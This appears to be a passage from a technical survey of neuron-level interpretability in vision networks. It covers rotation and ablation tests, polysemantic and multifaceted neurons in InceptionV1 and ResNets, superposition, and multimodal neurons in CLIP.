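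The scoring rule probably makes this worse. A neuron marks only about 0.5% of all pixels, so even one that marks only grey pixels will score below the 0.04 cutoff if grey covers more than an eighth of the dataset (0.005/0.125 = 0.04). The cutoff is arbitrary. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues used this score to test the claim that neurons match concepts no better than random directions do. If that is true, rotating a layer's axes should change which concepts the axes match, but not how many. If training aligns concepts with neurons, rotation should reduce that number.

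"Network Dissection" studied the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify 205 kinds of scenes, such as kitchens and coasts. It multiplied the layer's activations by a random rotation matrix, which gave 256 new directions, each a mixture of all the neurons. As with the scrambled word embeddings, this loses no information, because the rest of the network can begin by undoing the rotation.

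The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. The number of detectors declined as the rotation increased. Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

They also froze the lower layers of a scene classifier and retrained the upper layers from scratch on rotated activations, without supplying the inverse rotation. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% for upper layers retrained on the original activations. The upper layers therefore learn almost equally well whether or not concepts line up with neurons, yet in ordinary training concepts do line up with neurons to a considerable extent.

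This is good evidence against the conclusion of Szegedy and colleagues, but not against their observations. Zhou, Bau and colleagues show the best head detector among the rotated directions. Its top images look highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best single neuron. Someone who looked only at the top images would have thought the two were equally good.

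The alignment depends on how the network was trained. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues added batch normalization, which standardizes each neuron's activations during training, accuracy stayed at about 50% but the number of detectors fell substantially. They suspect batch normalization makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training. So two networks can perform equally well on the same task but differ a lot in how much we can learn from their individual neurons.

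### Neurons against better competitors

The rotation test shows that neurons are special compared with typical directions, but not that they are the best directions available. A random direction mixes all 256 neurons in arbitrary proportions, so single neurons might do much better than random directions even if the best direction for every concept were a combination of three neurons.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared neurons with directions chosen to be meaningful. They scored each neuron and direction by how similar its top five images were, according to a model of visual similarity. To check this measure against human judgement, they used it to predict people's answers in the large prediction experiment by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel. It predicted them reasonably well for the early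 layers of ResNet-50 but not for the later ones, so they used an early layer with 256 neurons. They grouped the layer's activation vectors into 256 clusters, and the directions they defined from these clusters scored higher than the neurons.

This suggests that better directions than the neurons exist, at least in that layer. However, the comparison somewhat favours the clusters. A cluster is a group of images with similar activations, so the top images along its direction are likely to resemble one another, and the score measures that resemblance.

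Axes can also be special in the sense that networks trained separately end up with matching neurons, which would mean the neurons aren't arbitrary. Checking for this requires no list of concepts and no judgement of similarity. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) tested it by gradually rotating the axes of one network and measuring how well they align with those of another. The original axes aligned better than chance between networks that differed in their random starting weights, their architecture or their training data.

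De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran a similar test on 12 language models. They used the coordinates of the residual stream instead of neurons. No nonlinearity is applied to each of these coordinates separately. They matched each coordinate in one model to the most correlated coordinate in another, then checked the correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is tiny but appeared in every pair of models. A rotation optimized to match the models gave a much better match than either.

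The optimized rotation is a useful addition to the method because it shows how far the original axes fall short of the best ones. De Varda and colleagues cite a study by Khosla and others, which also covers the sensory areas of the brain, as finding that the original axes come much closer to the optimum in vision networks. They add that a special axis need not be monosemantic. It can carry more information about a property than a random direction and recur across models while still responding to several unrelated things.

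### Whether the network needs its clearest neurons

Even a neuron with an obvious meaning could be unimportant to the network's output. Researchers usually test this by ablating the neuron, which means fixing its activation at zero, and measuring how much worse the network performs.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether ablation does more damage when the neuron has a clear preference for one class. They measured this preference with a class selectivity index:

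$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activation on all other classes. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

A neuron's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a small network trained on MNIST, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective neurons mattered less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In an ImageNet classifier, ablating selective neurons did no more damage than ablating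 unselective ones.

Morcos and colleagues also found that ablation more easily damaged networks that had memorized randomly labelled images than networks that had learned real patterns. They suggested that highly selective neurons might even be harmful, and that studying these neurons, or finding the inputs that most excite them, "may be misleading". If so, much feature visualization research had focused on the wrong neurons.

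However, Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure it for features. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes, and a neuron has an average activation of 10 on two unrelated classes and 0 on the rest. Then $\mu_{-\max}$ is 10/999, and the selectivity is 0.998. A neuron that detects wheels and has an average activation of 10 on 50 kinds of vehicles and 0 on the other classes has a selectivity of 0.91. The index gives the polysemantic neuron a higher score than the monosemantic one, so a low correlation between selectivity and importance doesn't tell us much about whether monosemantic neurons matter.

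Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected to the other half of the comparison, the measure of damage. They ablated a neuron that responds to beds in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scenes. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Ablating a neuron for waterfalls reduced accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Such losses barely change overall accuracy, because a loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

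For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, ablating the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some of this loss will be due to chance, since it is measured on the worst-hit of 365 classes, with 200 test images each. But when Zhou, Sun and colleagues ablated random directions in the same layer, the worst-hit classes lost less accuracy than when they ablated neurons. They confirmed that ablating more selective neurons reduces overall accuracy less, but found that it reduces accuracy on the worst-hit class more. So the two studies are compatible, and the disagreement was mostly about whether to look at overall accuracy or at the worst-hit class.

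Small groups of neurons have much larger effects. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another scene classifier. The four neurons that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Ablating these four lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Ablating larger groups gave the following results:

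| Neurons ablated | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| (Guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

The result for ski resorts was typical. Averaged over all 365 classes, ablating the 20 most important neurons for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while ablating the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. Neurons that mattered to many classes matched concepts better than neurons that mattered to one class or none. This makes sense if neurons detect things like snow and trees, which appear in many kinds of scenes, and it is another reason not to judge neurons by their class selectivity.

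Bau, Zhu and colleagues also ablated neurons in networks that generate images, where the effect is visible. In a network that generates images of churches, removing 20 neurons associated with trees erased more than half of the area covered by trees and left other objects intact. The network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden.

Ablation has limits that apply to all of these studies. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that if several neurons do the same job, removing any one of them may have little effect even though the job is essential. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective neurons. To test that, they added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalizes the neurons' average selectivity. Penalizing selectivity improved accuracy by over two points in one network. In another, they could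 cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while losing around two points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network.

They checked whether the penalized networks had moved the selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons, and found that it had mostly disappeared from the combinations too. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites these results as a sign that class selectivity in single neurons may be misleading.

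That seems right about what networks need in order to work well. But ordinary training does produce neurons for beds and waterfalls, and the network gets much worse at recognizing bedrooms and waterfalls without them, which matters more to someone trying to understand an existing network. Ablation doesn't show that a neuron has only one role, though, since removing a neuron for cats and cars would presumably harm the recognition of both.

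### The compromise of 2017

*Feature Visualization* reported in 2017 that random directions often seemed interpretable, "but at a lower rate than basis directions", meaning the neurons. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert considered their experience broadly consistent with both earlier findings. They gave no figures for either rate, and they picked the random directions in their illustrations by hand. But the rotation test fits their impression, since the rotated layer still had a fifth as many unique detectors as the original.

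If this is right, neurons are a sensible place to start looking for meaning in a network, but they may not be the best place. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took cases like unit 55 as a sign that neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network. They had no replacement, and wrote that "we have almost no clue how to select meaningful directions".

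## Polysemantic neurons in image classifiers

Unit 55, which responds to cats and cars, is evidence against neurons as units of explanation only if the cats and cars have nothing relevant in common. Many neurons have a single clear meaning even though they respond to images that look very different. A dog-head detector, for example, has to respond to heads facing left and heads facing right, which are two facets of one concept. Olah and colleagues call a neuron "multifaceted" if it responds to several different cases, and "polysemantic" only if those cases are unrelated. Every polysemantic neuron is therefore multifaceted, but most dog-head detectors are not polysemantic.

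The two can have the same arithmetic. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit in InceptionV1 in which separate neurons detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads over three layers. The two pathways inhibit each other, and then later neurons take positive input from both. One can simplify such a neuron to

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 f_{\text{left}} + w_2 f_{\text{right}} + b)$$

where $f_{\text{left}}$ and $f_{\text{right}}$ are the activations of the two earlier detectors. If the inputs were a cat detector and a car detector instead, the same formula would describe a polysemantic neuron.

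Someone has to judge whether the cases a neuron responds to belong together, and this isn't always clear. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that "airplane" and "airport" could be two concepts or a single concept of aviation. The paper counts a neuron for donuts and carrots as polysemantic, although both are food. It may help to ask whether the rest of the network needs to distinguish the cases. For example, left-facing and right-facing dogs count toward the same output, while cats and cars count toward different ones.

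### Sorting a neuron's images into facets

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tried to draw each facet of a neuron separately. They used a variant of AlexNet and the following procedure:

1. Collect images that activate the neuron. For an output neuron, these are the roughly 1,300 training images of its class. For a hidden neuron, they are the 1,000 images or patches that activate it most, out of 50,000 images.
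2. Record the activations of a whole layer on each image, which for the late layers gives 4,096 numbers.
3. Compress these to 50 numbers and then to two, using methods that keep similar images close together.
4. Divide the resulting points into ten clusters.
5. Average the 15 images closest to the centre of each cluster, and start activation maximization from this blurry average instead of from noise.

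For the "grocery store" output neuron, this produced images of rows of fruit, a cashier, and a storefront seen from the parking lot. For some of these images, the network assigned higher confidence to figs or custard apples than to a grocery store. These facets still belong to one concept because training assigns each output neuron to one class.

Hidden neurons, unlike output neurons, are not tied to a class label. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune saw no distinct facets in the first two layers, but the facets became increasingly varied from the third layer on. In the fully connected layers near the output, the optimized images often blended unrelated objects. One neuron produced a yellow dog combined with a bathtub wherever the optimization started. Another produced a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 images that activated it most also included whales and sharks, which suggested a neuron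 for "something underwater", but the larger set of images that activated it included bells, human faces and trucks.

If a neuron adds up evidence for two unrelated things, one would expect a blend, since a picture containing both excites it more than a picture of either. But Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune also considered that the turtle neuron might detect a circular outline vaguely like a pair of goggles, which most of its images contained. They tried two methods of highlighting the pixels responsible for the activation. One was too noisy to be useful. The other highlighted the outlines of divers and turtles, but also those of a bell, human heads and car wheels, which fits either explanation, and they left the question open.

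The clusters don't show how many facets a neuron has, because the algorithm always returns ten. It also groups images by how similarly the network represents them, so images in two clusters may activate the neuron for the same reason. *Feature Visualization* later wrote that the approach had "limited success".

*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) used clustering to find directions in activation space rather than to find starting images. One neuron responded to both apples and sports, and the method split it into two directions, each responding cleanly to one of the two concepts. For another neuron, which responds to many kinds of elliptical shapes, the method found only one cluster. Because it can return a single cluster, this method is closer to what a test for polysemanticity should do.

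### Whether unit 55 detects something shared

In 2017, *Feature Visualization* introduced unit 55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and cars, as an example of neurons that "represent strange mixtures of ideas". It contrasted this unit with one in a later layer that responds to many kinds of balls, which it treated as a mostly coherent idea. In 2020, Olah and colleagues called unit 55 polysemantic. The term fits only because the unit responds to cars as well as cats, since cat faces and cat legs are parts of the same animal.

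Based on images optimized to activate the neuron, Olah and colleagues reject the idea that it detects a shape cats and cars share. One such shape could be two shiny round objects side by side, since a cat's face has two eyes and the front of a car has two headlights. A neuron for that layout would respond to both and have a single, if unusual, meaning. But an optimizer would have no reason to draw whiskers if only the layout mattered. The neuron also responds to furry legs, which have neither eyes nor headlights.

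I think this rules out a neuron that detects only the layout. It doesn't rule out one that gets most of its activation from the layout and a little from whiskers or chrome, because the optimizer would add those to the image too. The table shows how much four invented earlier neurons might contribute to the neuron's activation in each case.

| Earlier neuron | Separate causes: cat | Separate causes: car | Mostly shared cause: cat | Mostly shared cause: car |
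|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of round shapes | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Whiskers | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fur | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chrome | 0 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The activations are the same in both cases, and the optimized images would contain the same objects. But the cosine similarity between the cat and car contributions is 0.03 if the causes are separate and 0.92 if they are mostly shared.

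*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) measures contributions like these in real networks. A neuron with activation $q$ contributes exactly $Wq$ to a later neuron's value before its nonlinearity, where $W$ is the weight between the two. The method computes these contributions for the inputs that activate the later neuron most, then clusters the contributions without fixing the number of clusters in advance. It replaces the later neuron with one smaller unit per cluster. Each unit receives the weights from the earlier neurons that matter most to its cluster, and the units share the remaining weights equally. Because the new weights add up to the old ones, the network's outputs don't change.

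Bağcı and colleagues use the example of a neuron that responds to dogs, violins and oceans, and report that the smaller units are more coherent than the original neurons. This is good evidence that many mixed neurons have separate causes. Olah and colleagues give no such breakdown for unit 55, so their conclusion about it is plausible but less secure than they suggest. Separate causes don't prove that a neuron is polysemantic, because the dog-head detector has separate causes for its left and right views.

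### The case for curve detectors

Olah and colleagues set a much higher standard for neurons that they considered monosemantic. Their main example was a family of neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each member prefers a different orientation. They gave seven lines of evidence:

1. Images optimized to excite a curve detector show curves.
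2. Photographs that strongly excite it contain curves in the expected orientation. Those that excite it moderately tend to contain less perfect curves, or curves at a slightly different angle.
3. It responds to artificially drawn curves near its preferred orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. If one gradually rotates a photograph that excites it, its activation falls while that of the next curve detector in the family rises.
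5. Its incoming weights amount to a readable algorithm. Earlier curve detectors excite it if they find a piece of the same curve in the right place, and inhibit it if they find a curve in the opposite orientation.
6. The later neurons that use it detect things made of curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a replacement by hand to follow this algorithm, and it behaved much like the original.

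Most of this evidence shows that curves excite the neuron but doesn't rule out other causes. Drawings of curves, for instance, can't reveal a response to cars. The best places to look for a second meaning are the photographs that moderately excite the neuron and its incoming weights. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of one in the weights, although they couldn't explain many small weights. They concluded that any other cause must be rare or weak.

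The team later examined one of these neurons more closely. One member labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for about 55% of the neuron's total activation. The team attributed much of the rest to labelling errors, because many of the images labelled as unrelated turned out to contain faint curves. That seems likely, but it means that even for one of the best-studied neurons in the network, the case for a single meaning rests partly on reinterpreting the exceptions. (Sparse autoencoders later revealed further curve features that no single neuron in the family had represented.)

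For unit 55, Olah and colleagues present only optimized images and dataset examples, the first two kinds of evidence. The lack of other evidence matters less here because showing that a neuron has two meanings is easier than showing that it has only one. It requires only one unrelated kind of image that reliably activates the neuron.

### Cataloguing InceptionV1

In a series of articles in Distill, a team of researchers set out to understand each of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons and its connections. They began with the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers and sorted them into families. Different families detect edges, lines, colour contrasts, curves, small circles and the boundaries of objects. One unexpected family detects places where a finely patterned area meets a smooth one, which helps to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

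The families were informal. The team suspected that some reflect real structure in the network, but described many as categories of convenience. It had studied some neurons for months and others for only a few minutes. In the last of the five layers, it found many neurons with no simple description, including some that seemed to be an early step toward detecting animal parts but still responded to many other things.

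In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah said that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. If "early vision" means the first five layers, the team understood about 850 of the 1,056 neurons there and about 2,150 of the remaining 9,000, or about a quarter.

The other 7,000 neurons are not necessarily polysemantic, because some may have a single meaning that nobody had worked out, and the team had hardly looked at others. The team published no count of polysemantic neurons, and Olah listed as open questions how common they are and whether anyone could detect them without inspecting each neuron by hand. The people who built the catalogue judged thousands of neurons to be understandable, but the catalogue gives little indication of how many are not.

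### Explaining neurons with logical formulas

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection by searching for a logical formula that combines concepts with AND, OR and NOT to describe each neuron, instead of a single concept.

Network Dissection labels the neuron in the earlier example a lamp detector, with an IoU of 0.14, although the neuron also responds to bells. If no pixel shows both a lamp and a bell, the formula "lamp OR bell" covers 270 pixels. Of these, 55 are among the 100 that the neuron marks, so the formula's IoU is 55/315, or 0.17. This is higher than the score for "lamp" alone, and the formula includes the neuron's response to bells.

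Because there were too many formulas to try them all, Mu and Andreas kept the ten best at each step and extended each with one more concept, until the formulas contained ten concepts. They applied this method to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring". The longer formula added pitches, baseball fields and tennis courts and excluded football fields, which suggests that the neuron responds to most kinds of sports fields.

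Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons and their formulas by hand:

| Judgement | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Related concepts, such as several kinds of tower | 50 | 39% |
| Concepts with unrelated names that look alike | 28 | 22% |
| A narrower version of one concept, such as water that isn't blue | 10 | 8% |
| At least some unrelated concepts (polysemantic) | 40 | 31% |

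The 28 neurons in the second row are important for the argument about unit 55. One of them detects vertical rails, although its formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The dataset had no label for vertical rails, so the search had to describe them through objects that have them. Mu and Andreas thought that, for about 40% of the 68 neurons whose concepts seemed unrelated by name, the concepts had a visual property in common. It is therefore reasonable to suspect a shared shape whenever a neuron appears to mix unrelated objects.

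The 31% could be too high or too low. It would be too high if a person missed a property that the concepts share. The search also adds concepts rather easily. Adding a concept with OR raises a score of 0.059 if the neuron marks more than about 6% of the concept's pixels and the concept doesn't overlap with those already in the formula. This threshold is well above the 0.5% of all pixels that the neuron marks, but it allows weak associations into the formula, and one unrelated concept among ten was enough for a neuron to count as polysemantic.

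Mu and Andreas looked only at the top 0.5% of each neuron's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and found a formula of up to three concepts for each range. They also inspected 128 neurons by hand and counted about 85% as polysemantic, meaning that the formulas for a neuron's ranges were not all related. One neuron's formulas included windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation strengths.

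This supports the suspicion that top images make neurons look too simple, but probably fewer than 85% of neurons have several real meanings. The formulas for the lowest activation range were nearly always lists of common colours, and the method produced the same kind of list on untrained networks, so weak activations may have no meaning. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that their judgements are subjective and that the numbers are only an indication.

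In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) tried to measure polysemanticity without a human judge. For each neuron in two late stages of ResNet-50, they clustered the 50 image patches that activate it most. Their index is high if the clusters are distinct, match different class labels and are easy to name. It was higher in the last stage than in the one before.

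I don't think the index measures polysemanticity. A neuron for dogs could score highly if its clusters matched breeds with separate labels, so the index can be high for any neuron with clearly separated facets. To check that the clusters were not due to chance, Gupta and Kumar compared them with clusters in randomly rotated copies of the data, but rotation preserves all distances, so the clusters stay equally distinct. Their other experiment is more convincing. They pasted patches matching a neuron's clusters into images, and this raised its activation significantly more than pasting random patches or pasting matching patches in the wrong place. The clusters therefore contain things that activate the neuron, whether or not those things are related.

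### Why one weight can't separate 25 connections

Even a complete list of a neuron's meanings wouldn't explain what the network does with them. Suppose neuron A responds to five unrelated features with strengths $f_1$ to $f_5$, and its activation is their sum. If a weight $w$ connects it to neuron B, it contributes

$$w h_A = w f_1 + w f_2 + w f_3 + w f_4 + w f_5$$

to B. All five features have the same weight, because B receives only the sum. If B also has five meanings, one would like to know how each of A's features affects the evidence for each of B's, which takes a table of 25 numbers. The network has only one number, $w$, and it applies to every entry in the table.

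Some effects of a weight between two polysemantic neurons will be useful and others will be accidents. If neuron A responds to cats and cars, and neuron B responds to pets and trucks, a positive weight from A to B might exist because cats are pets or because cars resemble trucks. The same weight also makes cars count as evidence for pets. Nobody can tell from the weight alone which effect training favoured.

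Mu and Andreas found that an accidental connection between concepts could change a network's classification. One neuron that contributes to the class "clean room", a dust-free laboratory, also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's classification changed from "corridor" to "clean room". This worked fairly reliably across different sizes and positions of the igloo. It didn't work on the other networks they tested, which suggests that this mix of responses was peculiar to the first network.

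Networks usually avoid such mistakes by combining several mixed neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives an example in which neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Suppose each feature activates its neurons with a strength of 1, and a later neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_A + h_B - 1.5)$$

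The later neuron outputs 0 for a cat ear alone and 0 for a dumbbell alone. A car wheel activates both A and B, which raises the output to 0.5, so the later neuron detects car wheels even though neither A nor B responds only to them. But a cat ear next to a dog nose also produces 0.5, so this method works only if such pairs rarely occur together. A researcher has to look at both A and B to see that it works.

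### A car detector spread over dog neurons

Olah and colleagues found what seems to be a real case of this in InceptionV1. A neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. It sends its signal to several neurons in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than to a better car detector, as one might expect.

The network already had a neuron for cars alone before it mixed the car and dog signals. This rules out the explanation that it mixed them because it couldn't easily tell dogs from cars, or because detecting one involves much of the same work as detecting the other. Olah and colleagues called this mixing superposition. They proposed that it frees neurons for other tasks, and that later layers can still recover the dog signal as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together.

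The circuit is much better evidence that the network mixes cars and dogs than of why it does. It is one example, and Olah and colleagues didn't test whether the network would perform worse if it kept them apart. The mixing could also be an accident of training that does little harm. Gupta and Kumar cite work in which polysemantic neurons arise for reasons other than a shortage of neurons, such as noise during training.

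Someone who labelled the circuit's dog neurons by their top images would find dogs, and might conclude that the layer has no information about cars. Labelling each neuron more carefully would not solve this problem. In the 2020 talk, Olah asked whether networks contain "hidden features" that researchers never see because they are always small parts of many neurons.

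## Multimodal neurons in CLIP

The best-understood neurons in InceptionV1 respond to things with a characteristic look, such as curves, fur and car windows. Several of the same researchers later described more abstract neurons in CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on pictures and their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that some individual neurons respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and pictures of its written name. They called these multimodal neurons. One would expect these neurons, if any, to stand for whole concepts.

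### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. At each training step, the model receives $N$ pictures and their $N$ captions and computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between every picture $i$ and every caption $j$. Training raises the $N$ similarities of the true pairs and lowers the other $N^2 - N$. The loss for picture $i$ is

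$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{k s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{k s_{ij}}}$$

where $k$ is a positive number that the model also learns. A second term of the same form compares each caption with all the pictures. Radford and colleagues set $N$ to 32,768, so the model has to pick out one caption from over 32,000.

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its vector with the vector of a caption written for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the class whose caption vector is most similar. With this method, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

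An ImageNet classifier only has to separate 1,000 classes, and none of them requires recognizing a particular politician. Captions often name people, places and events, so a model that matches captions to pictures benefits from recognizing these and from reading any text in the picture. Goh and colleagues add that language models tend to learn broad topics. If CLIP's text encoder does too, the image encoder needs visual counterparts of those topics to match it.

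Goh and colleagues studied only the image encoder, so when they report that a neuron responds to a word, they mean a picture of the word, such as a sign or black letters on a white background. They studied the final convolutional layer of four CLIP models, mainly RN50x4, an enlarged ResNet-50 with 2,560 neurons in that layer.

### Spider-Man and Halle Berry

These neurons became famous through a comparison from neuroscience. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) showed pictures to eight people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The electrodes recorded 993 units in the medial temporal lobe, an area involved in memory. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to varied pictures of the same person, building, animal or object.

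One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, and to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other pictures of Catwoman. It also responded to her written name. These have no simple visual property in common. Only eight of the 132 units responded to both a person or object and its written name.

CLIP has a Spider-Man neuron that responds to photographs of people in the costume, comic-book drawings of the character, spiders, and the printed word "spider". Goh and colleagues contrast it with a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects human faces but barely responds to drawings of faces or to text.

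The Spider-Man neuron is less selective than the Halle Berry cell, which responded to one woman and did not respond to the other names in the experiment. The Spider-Man neuron also responds to spiders, which are linked to the superhero mainly by a word and a story, and to other heroes and villains from the films and comics.

Goh and colleagues resisted the term "grandmother neuron", which suggests a neuron that responds to only one thing, because their neurons also respond, more weakly, to associated things. For example, a Barack Obama neuron responds to Michelle Obama, and a neuron for mornings responds to breakfast. They also avoided "concept neuron", a term neuroscientists sometimes use for cells like the Halle Berry neuron, because they feared it would lead people to read too much into artificial neurons. They preferred to think of their neurons as visual versions of the topics in word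 embeddings.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues didn't claim that each of their cells stood for one thing either. Some units responded to more than one person, and the sessions were too short to test more than a tiny share of possible pictures. The researchers also thought that finding any effective pictures suggested that cells respond to more than one thing. If a patient knows 10,000 people, places and things, and each cell responds to exactly one, showing 90 of them would excite fewer than 1% of the cells. About 14% of the units responded to at least one picture, although this figure is somewhat inflated, since the researchers chose many pictures that had drawn responses in an earlier session.

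Eight of the 51 units responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. But six of these were mixed signals that the researchers couldn't separate into single cells, so each double response may have come from two cells with one preference each. The cell that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston is better evidence, because the next day it responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Brain cells of this kind therefore seem to be associative too.

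### A concept, a topic or a mixture

Goh and colleagues looked most closely at a neuron for Donald Trump, the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model. They divided the neuron's range of activation into equal intervals, took a fixed number of images from each, and had someone sort about 650 images into categories without seeing the activations. They measured activation before the ReLU, in standard deviations from zero.

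Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. Weaker activations often came from people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. In a separate test with photographs of well-known people speaking at a microphone, the strength of the response roughly followed how closely one would associate each person with Trump. Photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. consistently gave values at least four standard deviations below zero. (The ReLU turns these into zeros, so later parts of the network don't receive them.)

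The 90% figure describes only the top of the range. Goh and colleagues took the same number of images from each interval, so strong activations make up a far larger share of their sample than of ordinary data. If one image in 100,000 exceeded 30 standard deviations and one in 500 fell between 5 and 10, there would be 200 moderate activations for every extreme one. The sample also doesn't show how many pictures of Trump fail to activate the neuron.

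Goh and colleagues report that the Trump neuron helps CLIP represent Pence, so the network uses at least some of the neuron's weaker activations, and they are not all noise around a single concept. This finding and the neuron's responses to campaign slogans and political symbols fit the view that it represents a topic better than the view that it represents a single person.

A neuron for part of Africa is a harder case. Someone labelled more than 400 images for it, again without seeing the activations. Flags, country names and other national symbols produced the strongest activations. Medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people in the picture. Goh and colleagues call it the East Africa neuron, although the word that activates it most is "Ghana", a West African country, which shows how rough these labels can be.

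The neuron could have a single meaning even though the content changes with activation strength. Suppose a certain flag is 1,000 times as common in pictures related to the region as in other pictures, while dark skin is 5 times as common. A neuron that adds up the natural logarithms of these ratios gets 6.9 from the flag and 1.6 from dark skin. Flags then dominate the strongest activations, and faces dominate the medium ones because faces occur in many more pictures. Goh and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind. If they are right, the neuron represents one topic, for which a flag is strong evidence and ethnicity is weak evidence.

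"Topic neuron" is a loose label, because almost any things that captions often mention together can form a topic. One CLIP neuron responds to pictures of the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". The model associates these two groups of words, presumably because it learned to from its training data, but nobody should treat them as one concept. An accurate label for this neuron has to mention both groups. Whether a neuron represents a topic or a mixture therefore depends partly on which associations a person finds reasonable, and so does any count of polysemantic neurons.

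### Fifty neurons checked by hand

Goh and colleagues made such a count for a sample of 50 neurons from the final layer:

| Judgement | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 38 | 76% |
| Polysemantic, with interpretable facets | 9 | 18% |
| Not yet interpretable | 3 | 6% |

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" gives a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88% for the interpretable share. The same calculation for the polysemantic share gives roughly 7% to 29%, or about 200 to 700 of the layer's 2,560 neurons.

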